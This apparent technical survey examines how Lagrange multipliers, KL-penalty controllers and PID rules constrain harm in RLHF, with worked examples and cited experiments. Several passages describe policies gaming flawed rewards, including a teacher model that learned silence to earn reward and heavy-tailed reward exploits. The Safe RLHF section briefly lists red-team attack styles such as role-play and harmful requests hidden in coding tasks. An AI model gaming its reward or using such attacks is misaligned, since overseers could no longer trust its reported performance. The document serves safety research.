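Reinforcement learning is not convex either, but Paternain and colleagues prove that its constrained form has no gap if the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (*Slater's condition*). The proof depends on policies being allowed to act at random. Each policy spends some share of its time taking each action in each situation, with later moments counting for less. The average reward and cost are weighted sums of these shares, and for any mixture of two policies' shares, there is a policy that has those mixed shares. The problem is therefore linear in the shares, and linear problems of this kind have no gap.

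A random policy also closes the gap in the cosine problem. Picking π/2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise gives an average sine of exactly 0.2 and an average cosine of 0.80, the same value as the dual search. But this policy breaks the limit as badly as possible one time in five, because the guarantee covers only the average.

Some natural limits violate Slater's condition. If the developer allows no harm at all in the boldness example, only x = 0 qualifies, and no setting keeps harm strictly below the limit. The multiplier then never settles at a finite value. With the same start and step size as before, it reaches about 16 after 1,000 steps and is still rising, while harm approaches zero without reaching it.

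A neural network can't represent every policy, which reopens the gap slightly. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by

(B₀ + ΛB) · ε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the largest mismatch between any policy and the network's closest imitation of it, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each later step count for less. B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With B₀ = B = 1, Λ = 2.5, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 3.5, while the highest possible total reward is 100. The bound grows with the multipliers, so an imperfect network matters most where the limit is strict.

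They also prove that dual ascent gets close to the right value, provided that for every λ the training algorithm finds a policy within some fixed distance of the best one. In their experiment, an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges, and had to avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When they solved for the best policy exactly at each λ, the gap effectively vanished. With a single training step per update, it shrank more slowly. When they made the agent treat large blocks of the grid alike, the gap grew, and at the coarsest setting the agent couldn't learn the task.

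Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in the literature output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, so they can't represent arbitrary policies. This objection doesn't apply to a language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token. But nobody knows how large the network's mismatch or the training algorithm's shortfall is for a large model, so the theorem is a reason to use the method there but doesn't guarantee the result of any particular run.

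The gap can also return when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the policy must do well in the worst of several possible environments. The gap is zero if only one environment is possible and positive otherwise. This matters for safety because developers often want a limit to hold in conditions that differ from training.

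### The final policy

A zero duality gap describes the value of the Lagrangian and doesn't guarantee that the final policy is a good one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple counterexample. A robot moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Tossing a fair coin to choose each move solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

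No pair of multipliers makes this policy the only optimal one. Time at the base is worth 1, and time in each region is worth that region's multiplier. If one multiplier is larger, the robot never visits the other region. If both are equal but below 1, the best policies spend half their time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If both are above 1, the robot does best to stay in one region forever. If both are 1, every policy gets the same total reward, including the wrong ones.

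Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a guarantee for the whole sequence of behaviour. If λ keeps updating while the robot operates, its running averages satisfy every limit in the long run, and its reward falls short of the best possible by at most a small amount proportional to the step size. The proof requires Slater's condition, bounded rewards and unbiased measurements. They stress that one can't stop at some step and expect that step's policy to be close to optimal. They therefore make λ an input to the policy and keep updating λ after deployment.

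Developers of chat models normally freeze the model and discard the multiplier when training ends, so they deploy the last iterate, which this guarantee doesn't cover. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* raises the same objection, that the Lagrangian guarantee holds only on average over the policies seen in training, and adds that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't possible. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the update to address the last iterate. Its method handles several hard requirements at once, each with its own multiplier, and gives softer goals fixed weights.

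*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that control machines, notes that approximation and sampling errors can push even the expected cost over the limit in practice, and that the usual constrained methods provide no guarantees about any single run of a robot.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues brought dual ascent to language models in 2023. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same kinds of prompts. Its responses to their evaluation prompts were split almost evenly between safe and unsafe. In each of three training rounds, they trained new reward and cost models on labelled responses from the current language model, then trained the language model against both.

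The cost model's training loss had one term for ranking responses by harm and another for putting harmful and harmless responses on opposite sides of zero. The second term is necessary for a multiplier because ranking alone doesn't set a fixed zero to compare with a limit. When Dai and colleagues instead used the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

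The original constraint required every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Standard reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so training limited the average cost instead, which allows very safe answers on some prompts to offset harmful ones on others. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third.

Their update also differs from the textbook rule. It adjusts the logarithm of λ, using a moving average of the cost:

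ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C − d),

where α is the step size. This keeps λ above zero without a cut-off. But because λ also appears on the right-hand side, a small multiplier reacts slowly. Take the later rounds' step size of 0.04 and a cost that stays one unit above the limit. The textbook rule would raise λ from 0.1 to 1 in 23 updates, and the logarithmic rule needs about 225. After a long period of slack, a model could become harmful again well before the penalty recovered. Dai and colleagues don't report this happening, and they restarted λ at 0.5 or 1 in every round, which limits the risk.

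The published curve of λ comes from the first round and falls once the policy meets the constraint. It can't show whether the policy was really within the safety limit, because the cost plotted beside it comes from the same model that drives λ. Crowdworkers provided independent evidence, and by their labels, harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In their comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score computed from pairwise preferences, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268.

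From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model with new prompts and added the successful ones to the safety prompts. Some attacks made the model play a role or argue for the advantages of something harmful. Others hid the harmful instruction inside a larger task, such as writing a computer program. In other cases, the model refused but still gave harmful information in the same answer. By then the model handled most of the original safety prompts, so without the new ones the tuner would have had little left to measure.

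The cost model's accuracy fell from about 96% to about 85% when the new prompts were introduced, so the multiplier was based on the most accurate cost estimates when the prompts were easiest. Dai and colleagues observed that training in the third round mostly maintained harmlessness instead of improving it, while the responses moved towards higher reward, as happens when a policy has slack under the safety limit.

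### Versions for images and robots

Later work on text has mostly changed the constraint or moved the tuning elsewhere. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning, while the paper's own method leaves the model frozen and makes the trade-off during text generation. Researchers who applied dual ascent to images and robots kept more of the original design and reported more detail about the multiplier.

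Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, trained models that answer questions about images. They found that the plain update could make the model collapse, so they put an upper bound on the multiplier λ. In their published curve, λ rises quickly to the bound and stays there while the model becomes safer. It then oscillates with the cost near the limit and finally declines to zero as the curves level off. They interpret the final phase as convergence.

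Other results in the paper give reason to check that zero. When one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, was trained on helpfulness alone, GPT-4o judged its answers safer than the original model's in only 23.5% of comparisons, so reward alone did not lead to safety there. The figure was 57.9% with the multiplier, a modest gain, and 95.7% with reinforcement learning on safety preferences alone. Using GPT-4o as the judge gives some protection against a cost model that misses harm. Together, the results suggest that the limit allowed more harm than the model had to produce, although the multiplier also preserved helpfulness, and the model won 77% of comparisons on it.

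The cost model needed much more data than the reward model. With 5,000 labelled pairs, the reward model reached 82.2% ranking accuracy, while the cost model reached 54.5%, barely above chance. With 15,000 pairs, the cost model reached 79.3%. A team that collects few safety labels may therefore have a multiplier that responds largely to noise.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied the method to a simulated household robot that finds and picks up objects. It counted safety violations as the cost and set the limit at 20% of the cost of an earlier model trained only for success. Over three tasks, total cost was 83.58% lower than that model's, and success was slightly higher. Tighter limits produced lower costs, and no fixed penalty that met the limit achieved as much success.

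Setting the limit at 20% of an earlier model's harm is a convention and does not show that this level of harm is acceptable. On the object-finding task, the limit is about 2.3 violations per episode. The trained robot averaged 1.85 in ordinary tests, but it exceeded the limit, averaging between 2.5 and 3.2, when Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials of the rooms. That was still far below the earlier model's average of 12.4 in ordinary tests.

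In another experiment, they kept the training method but used single rooms without the narrow corners, fragile objects and other dangers they had built into the full set. In the same tests, the resulting robot averaged 5.01 violations, nearly three times as many as the one trained in the full set, and succeeded in 64.5% of episodes instead of 86.5%. A robot trained in the full set with a fixed penalty averaged 4.76 violations, so the choice of scenes mattered more here than the choice between a fixed and an adjustable penalty.

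*SafeDojo* measures cost in a learned video model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. The cost is the average predicted chance of a collision over the 16 riskiest moments, and the limit is 0.2. At the checkpoint the researchers selected, the predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit. They state that this doesn't establish whether the deployed robot meets the original constraint, because the figure is a prediction and a stand-in for total cost.

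The starting value of λ also had a large effect. On one task, the robot finished safely in 38% of trials when λ started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6. Training included only 20 to 100 policy updates, and with a step size of 0.05, each update could lower λ by at most 0.01, so a run of 20 updates that starts at 0.6 can't end below 0.4. In a short run, the developer may still be choosing the coefficient by hand, through its starting value. By contrast, Ji and colleagues found that win rates stayed near 70% for different starting values.

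The evidence that adjustment helped is also thin here. With a starting value of 0.3, the adjustable multiplier gave 48% safe success and 60% overall success on that task, compared with 46% and 68% for a constant multiplier. *ShieldVLA* (2026), which presents a competing method for robots, lists oscillation, sensitivity to settings and a limit that covers only average cost as known weaknesses of the Lagrangian approach. Its method uses a learned estimate of which situations are still safe to decide when the training objective should pursue the task.

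## KL controllers

A KL controller adjusts its coefficient by feedback, as a Lagrange multiplier does, but the feedback is the policy's distance from another model, not a measure of harm. Developers who rely on it for safety assume that a policy close to a well-behaved model will also behave well. The coefficient can fall a long way while the controller works as designed, and how much that matters for safety depends on how well this assumption holds.

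### The KL penalty

The KL divergence of a policy π from a reference model ρ is the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over responses y drawn from the policy. It is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a policy always gives a response that the reference gives one time in 100, the divergence is 4.6 nats, rising to 10 nats if the reference gives that response one time in 22,000. For text, the divergence over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, or word fragment (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025).

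In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise articles and to continue stories in a happy or vivid style. A reward model trained on human choices scored each response y. They subtracted a penalty from this score, β log(π(y)/ρ(y)), where π is the policy being trained, ρ is the original model and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty kept the output varied and the policy near the text on which the reward model was valid. Labellers judged the stories only on style, so the penalty was also needed to keep them coherent. Without it, a policy trained for positive sentiment wrote strings of disconnected words.

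For a given β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward. Suppose the reference gives a harmful response to some prompt 1% of the time, and a flawed reward scores it one point above the harmless alternative. The best policy then gives the harmful response 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 6.9% at β = 0.5 and 95% at β = 0.133. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if the reference gives two outputs the same probability, their relative probability under the best policy depends only on the reward.

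### The two classic controllers

One version of PPO, the training algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, penalises the KL divergence between the policy before and after each update. It halves the penalty's coefficient, β, if this divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, doubles it if the divergence is above 1.5 times the target, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On seven simulated robot tasks, with the best result scaled to 1, the adaptive penalty averaged between 0.68 and 0.74 depending on the target, and fixed penalties averaged between 0.62 and 0.72. PPO's better-known version uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and averaged up to 0.82.

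PPO's penalty limits how far the policy moves in each step but not in total, because the policy it is measured against is also updated during training. Periodically replacing a fixed reference with the current policy has a similar effect. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training in k such stages should lead to the same policy as a single stage with β divided by k. Ten stages at β = 0.1 would therefore constrain the policy only as much as one stage at β = 0.01, though a plot of β would be flat. In the paper's experiments, however, resets improved the true reward.

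Ziegler and colleagues measured KL from the original model and used a gentler rule:

e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

The KL target was meant to make experiments comparable, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the original model. The target was 6 nats for vivid stories and 10 nats for happy ones.

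The clipping means that β can change by at most 2% per update.

| Measured KL | Error before clipping | Change in β per update | Result if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the target | −0.5 | −2% | 13% of its start after 100 updates |
| At the target | 0 | 0 | No change |
| 1.2 times the target | +0.2 | +2% | Doubles in 35 updates |
| 10 times the target | +9 | +2% | Doubles in 35 updates |

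KL can stay at half the target in a healthy run if the policy learns slowly or finds a high reward close to the reference. β also falls at the start of every run, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference, with a KL of zero. The story runs used two million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches. If β changed once per batch, it could fall by 87% in the first 5% of training.

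In the example above, suppose β starts at 1 and the target is 6 nats. Even a policy that always gives the harmful response is only 4.6 nats from the reference, so β falls by 2% at every update. If the policy stays optimal for the current β, the harmful share rises from 2.7% to 95% in 100 updates, while the divergence remains below the target.

The controller responds too slowly to a sudden surge in KL. It raises β no faster when KL is 10 times the target than when it is 1.2 times the target, and after β has fallen for 100 updates, it takes 102 to return to its starting value. PPO's rule can double β in one update, but it can also cut β to an eighth of its value in three.

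A variant in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) multiplies β by 1.5 when KL is more than twice the target, but halves it when KL is less than half the target. One increase and one decrease leave β at 75% of its previous value, and five such pairs leave it at 24%. Large fluctuations around the target could therefore weaken the penalty even if the average KL matched the target.

### Comparison with a Lagrange multiplier

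*KLip-PPO* (2026) describes PPO's adjustment as a dual gradient step, the kind of update used to adjust a Lagrange multiplier. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements Ziegler's rule, and its documentation says the coefficient decreases when the KL divergence is below the target so that the model can move further from the reference. As with a harm limit, a developer who picks 10 nats as an outer bound should therefore expect training to use all 10 if the reward keeps rising with distance from the reference.

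A Lagrange multiplier can fall to zero, but it rises again at full speed once the cost exceeds the limit. β changes by a percentage of its current value, so it can become negligible without ever reaching zero, and a check that it is still positive would not detect this. After 500 updates with the KL at half the target, β is at about 1/24,000 of its starting value and needs 510 updates at the maximum rate to recover.

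### Small divergence with large changes in behaviour

A bug in the work of Ziegler and colleagues produced a model that wrote fluently but behaved badly. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. As a result, training still favoured natural language but rewarded the continuations that people rated lowest. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished.

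The average divergence can also stay small while a rare harm becomes much more common. Suppose the reference produces some dangerous response one time in a million. A policy that produces it 1.2% of the time, 12,000 times as often, is only 0.1 nats from the reference if the rest of its behaviour stays the same. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses Ziegler's controller with a target of 0.1 on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. If that target refers to whole responses, it would allow this increase.

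*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that rare responses can make the KL penalty completely ineffective when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a high score falls more slowly than exponentially as the score rises. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then average 2,000, so raising their chance from one in a million to one in 1,000 adds about 2 to the average reward and about 0.006 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the chance of scores above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million adds the same reward but only about 0.00001 nats. The policy can therefore gain unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence, even if the extreme scores are errors and its true quality doesn't improve.

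The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, so this exploit was not available. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores, but a policy that used the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have been about 13 nats from the base model and gained only 0.026 in reward. Based on a toy model, they still suspect that holding KL at a fixed target could leave true quality close to its original level, because the policy can make its exploits more extreme without moving further from the base model.

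In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the reference model. A model trained to imitate people can't be certain what they would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to simple behaviour that people would never show. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that behaviour. The paper proves that, for an idealised imitator, after any unprecedented event there is a policy with nearly the highest possible reward whose distance from the imitator is at most roughly the length of a short computer program describing the reward and the event, among other things. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. The ideal imitator can't be built, so the theorem doesn't give a figure for any real model.

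They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher and was rewarded when a student, whose lines Mixtral wrote, replied positively. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the policy was designed so that its total KL over each 256-token conversation could not exceed a cap. With a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student earned a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used most of the allowed KL. After that, Mixtral was likely to continue the pattern itself, so further silence added little KL. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model in 88.7% of comparisons with this teacher, and in 84.7% with a teacher limited to 10 nats. The experiment had only seven runs, and the researchers discarded one because it earned too little reward.

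With the same total KL budget, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend thinking in terms of total KL. A small KL per token can add up to a large total. *Pixelis* (2026), a method for models that reason about images, has a target of 0.15 nats per token, or 30 nats over 200 tokens.

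An average over tokens can also miss the few that determine the outcome. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. One training method, which had no KL penalty, left more than 83% of token positions almost unchanged, and a more restrictive method left more than 98% almost unchanged. Yet swapping a small fraction of tokens between the old and new models recovered or erased the gains in accuracy. If harmful behaviour depends on equally few tokens, most of a response can stay close to the reference while its outcome changes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a similar point about long tasks, where a small change in one action can make a bad state much more likely. In its experiments, penalising changes in the states a policy reaches worked consistently better than penalising changes in its actions.

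Finally, a KL penalty preserves the reference model's faults as well as its strengths. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), raising β from 0.005 to 0.01 held back the safety training, and the rate at which the model resisted attacks fell from 98.3% to 93.6%.

### Why distance still matters

A KL limit still caps how often a policy can exploit a flaw. In the one-in-a-million example, a policy within 0.1 nats of the reference can't produce the dangerous response more than about 1.2% of the time, however high the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are light-tailed, bounding KL also bounds the reward a policy can gain. Cohen and colleagues argue for KL over total variation distance, another common measure, because limiting total variation distance still allows a policy to do things the reference would never do, which a finite KL rules out.

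Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained policies on smaller, imperfect ones. As KL grew, the true score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods without a separate reward model. A KL target below the peak would therefore prevent much of the damage, though a developer can't find the peak from the imperfect reward alone. The KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given KL, so Gao and colleagues liken it to stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

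Two later results support a penalty when the reward is unreliable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, while a policy trained on a reward model that gives cautious scores could perform well even far from the reference policy. In *Where to Look* (2026), reinforcement learning lowered the success rate of a model that searches for a given viewpoint from 24.8% to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% at β = 0.01. The stronger penalty reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains this limit by noting that KL controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction.

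Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to safety in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, which studies training on rewards that a program can check, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. They prove that the best KL-penalised policy is exactly as safe as the reference model if success and safety are statistically independent under that model. Otherwise, the safety rate changes by at most √χ², where χ² is another measure of the policy's distance from the reference.

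This second bound weakens quickly as β falls. In the example with a 1% harmful response, it allows a change of 17 percentage points at β = 1, where the true change is 1.7. At β = 0.133, where the true change is 94 points, it allows more than 100 and so rules nothing out.

Cho and colleagues found that safety held steady or improved on five sets of harmful prompts after models were trained on mathematics or code. This is encouraging for those tasks, where a harmful answer rarely helps to earn the reward, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where unsafe shortcuts increase the reward.

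### Training without a KL term

Many developers have stopped using adaptive penalties. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes developers returning to small fixed coefficients and, for many reasoning models, dropping the KL term. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were both trained without one. TRL, a popular training library, has deleted its version of Ziegler's controller, although PyTorch's version is still available.

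Lambert's explanation is that checkable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones. Reinforcement learning also tends to find solutions near the original model even without a penalty. In long tasks with many tool calls, the more urgent problem is a mismatch between the model that generates the training data and the one being updated, and newer methods limit that mismatch instead. When he and his co-workers trained a model to operate a computer terminal, they found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0.

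Other results are mixed. In *AGPO* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 77.2% without the KL penalty (β = 0) and 76.3% at β = 0.001, but performance declined noticeably when training continued without the penalty for hundreds of steps. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. That term measured distance from the policy that generated the data, so the result supports limiting each step more than it supports using a fixed reference.

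Some safety training also omits the KL penalty. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) sets both of its KL coefficients to zero and takes its safety reward from another model, which classifies responses as safe or unsafe. A coefficient of zero can't drift, but if that model fails to detect some kind of harm, no penalty keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour.

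### Recent adaptive schemes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and β appears inside its loss. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) chooses a value of β for each pair and carries the average forward. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) presents DualLoop-DPO, which adjusts β in two ways. A fast adjustment temporarily raises β on batches where the model is uncertain. A slow adjustment raises the base value of β when a moving average of KL is above the target and lowers it when the average is below. The slow adjustment leaves β unchanged when the average is within 10% of the target (the *dead band*), and it keeps β between 0.05 and 2.0.

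The slow adjustment may move β in the wrong direction. It raises β when the model has drifted too far from the reference, but at the start of DPO training a higher β makes the updates larger, which Chai warns can cause excessive drift. A higher β does keep the model closer eventually, because the updates fade sooner. For the preference probability implied by the loss to reach 90%, the model must shift the log-odds between the two responses by 22 at β = 0.1 but only by 11 at β = 0.2. In a run of 120 steps, however, the larger early updates may matter more.

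DualLoop-DPO beat the version with a fixed β in about 86% of comparisons judged by two AI models. On a safety test, it beat the fixed version in 83.3% of comparisons but beat the untrained model in only 30.5%. Adaptive control reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it. Chai trained on about 300 preference pairs with one random seed, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Other schemes adjust the penalty according to the reward. *GuirlVG* (2025) strengthens the penalty in proportion to each response's reward, because high-reward responses are the most likely to cause over-optimisation. On a task of locating items on a screen, this improved results by 1.8% over the best fixed β. The controller in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) follows the sign of its reward signal and has no KL target.

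### Floors, dead bands and one-sided updates

A *floor* stops β from falling below a set value, and a *one-sided update* lets β rise but never fall. The table shows each safeguard applied to the earlier example, which uses Ziegler's rule, a target of 6 nats and a starting β of 1.

| Safeguard | β after 100 updates | Harmful responses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 95% | |
| Dead band of 10% | 0.133 | 95% | Chai measured a negligible effect |
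| Floor at 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.9% | Chai tested a floor and cap together |
| One-sided update | 1 | 2.7% | Argument only |

In Chai's tests, the win rate fell from 86% to 80% without the limits on β, and to 78% without the moving average. Removing the dead band made almost no difference. These comparisons used at most 200 prompts, so chance could account for about five points either way. The judges also scored general quality. The tests don't show whether the floor or the cap made the difference. If the KL had stayed at half the target, β would have needed about 139 steps to fall from its initial 0.1 to the floor, which is longer than the whole run.

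A dead band keeps β from moving when KL fluctuates slightly around the target, but β still falls if KL stays far below it. An update that can only raise β would prevent this, but a single false surge in KL would leave β too high for the rest of training. The most similar method with test results is Lu and Jiang's COVER, whose weights also never fall.

A floor also limits how long recovery takes. If β can't fall below half its normal value, Ziegler's rule can restore it in 35 updates. But the floor has to be close to a value known to keep harm low. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) adds a floor of 0.01 to PPO's rule, and *Pixelis* has a floor of 0.001. In the example, either floor would let the harmful share reach almost 100%.

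## Delay and oscillation in multiplier updates

A Lagrange multiplier depends on the sum of past violations, so it responds late even when those violations are measured accurately. The policy can become more harmful while the penalty is still falling, and then too cautious while the penalty is still rising. Several changes to the update reduce these swings, but the policy may still be unsafe at the last training step.

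### Why the multiplier lags behind the policy

Dual ascent adds η(C − d) to λ at every update, so while λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the running total of C − d. Engineers call this *integral control*, because an integral is a running total. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that cost and λ oscillated in safe reinforcement learning, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind. Such oscillation is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

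A variant of the boldness example shows the delay. Suppose the reward and the harm both equal x, and the limit on harm is 0.2. Training raises x while λ is below 1 and lowers it while λ is above 1, and it moves faster the further λ is from 1. Let the step size for λ be 25 times the policy's, with both very small, and start the run at x = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. The two then repeat this cycle indefinitely:

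| Point in the cycle | Harm (limit 0.2) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at its lowest | 0.1 | 1.0, falling |
| Harm rising through the limit | 0.2 | 0.5, its lowest |
| Harm at its highest | 0.3 | 1.0, rising |
| Harm falling through the limit | 0.2 | 1.5, its highest |

Between the first two rows, harm doubles while λ halves. λ keeps falling because harm is still below the limit and the update doesn't depend on whether harm is rising or falling. When harm reaches the limit, the penalty is at its weakest and harm is rising fastest. Harm is above the limit for half of the run.

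This kind of drift can happen even when the cost model is accurate. The cost really is below the limit, but it will soon reach it. A run that is settling down can also show a falling λ and a cost below the limit, so a developer also needs to check whether the cost is rising.

### The oscillator equation

John Platt and Alan Barr analysed these swings in 1988, and Stooke and colleagues build on their derivation. The problem is to minimise f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, where x now stands for all the policy's parameters. In safe reinforcement learning, f is the negative of the reward and g is the cost minus the limit. With a dot for the rate of change during training, gradient updates with very small steps follow

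ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg,

where ∇ marks a gradient and α is the step size for λ relative to the policy's. Differentiating the first equation produces a term −λ̇∇g, and replacing λ̇ with αg gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term on the left pulls the parameters back towards the limit, and A, which combines the curvatures of f and g, acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed that the system converges to a solution that meets the constraint if A is positive definite, which means that the friction opposes movement in every direction. The system may still oscillate as it converges, at a frequency that depends on α.

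In the original boldness example, where harm is x² and the limit is 0.04, the equation becomes

ẍ + 2λẋ + 2αx(x² − 0.04) = 0.

At the solution, λ is 2.5 and the friction is 5, so any swings near it die out, and they occur only if α is above about 39. In the variant with harm equal to x, the reward and the harm both have zero curvature, so there is no friction and the swings never die out. The friction in the original example is proportional to λ, so a multiplier that has fallen too low damps the swings less. A neural network's reward and cost can curve in either direction, so a developer can't assume that A is positive definite.

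Stooke and colleagues add friction by making λ depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated violation. The second equation becomes λ̇ = αg + βġ, which adds β∇g∇gᵀ, a term that is never negative, to A. In the frictionless variant, where α is 25, the motion then follows ẍ + βẋ + 25(x − 0.2) = 0, and a β of 10 is enough to stop the oscillation.

### The PID rule

PID control, which is common in industry, combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. At each update, the version by Stooke and colleagues takes the latest cost C and computes

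Δ = C − d

∂ = max(0, C − previous C)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

The three K values, called gains, set the strength of each term. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule reduces to dual ascent.

The proportional term, K_P Δ, raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls below it. The derivative term, K_D ∂, adds to the penalty when the cost is rising, even below the limit, but never subtracts from it when the cost is falling. The integral term is still necessary because Δ and ∂ are both zero once the cost has settled at the limit, so only the running total can keep λ at the positive value that holds the policy there.

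The total has a floor of zero because a long safe period would otherwise drive it far below zero. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost stays at 15 for 100 updates. Starting from zero, a total without a floor would fall to −1,000. If the cost then jumped to 45, the total would take 50 updates to return to zero, and the integral term would add no penalty until then. With the floor, the integral term would start adding a penalty at the first update after the jump.

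The next table compares the full rule with its integral term alone. The limit is 25, and the gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1. Before the first row, the cost was 20 and the total was 100.

| Cost | Δ | I | ∂ | λ, integral term only | λ, full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | −1 | 99 | 4 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| 30 | 5 | 104 | 6 | 1.04 | 2.14 |
| 26 | 1 | 105 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 20 | −5 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

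The full rule strengthens the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. Compared with the integral term alone, it doubles the penalty at the peak and halves it in the last row, where the lower penalty makes the rule more vulnerable to a faulty measurement. If the cost model wrongly output 14 at the next update, the full rule would cut λ to zero, while the integral term alone would give 0.89. However, the full rule would recover faster after the error. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms over several updates, which limits the effect of a single bad reading.

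### Tests of PID control

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. They used a simple point robot, a car and Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. In the main comparison, the limit on total cost per 1,000-step episode ranged from 25 for the point robot to 200 for Doggo on a button task. They varied K_I over at least three orders of magnitude, tried proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs per setting. They measured safety by adding up the amounts by which the cost exceeded the limit during training, so periods below the limit could not offset violations.

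The plain multiplier oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. For K_I below 0.1, adding the proportional term reduced the summed violations on all four tasks compared. This is useful because developers rarely know the right K_I in advance. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a Doggo task. It also slowed the rise in cost when the researchers raised the limit partway through a run.

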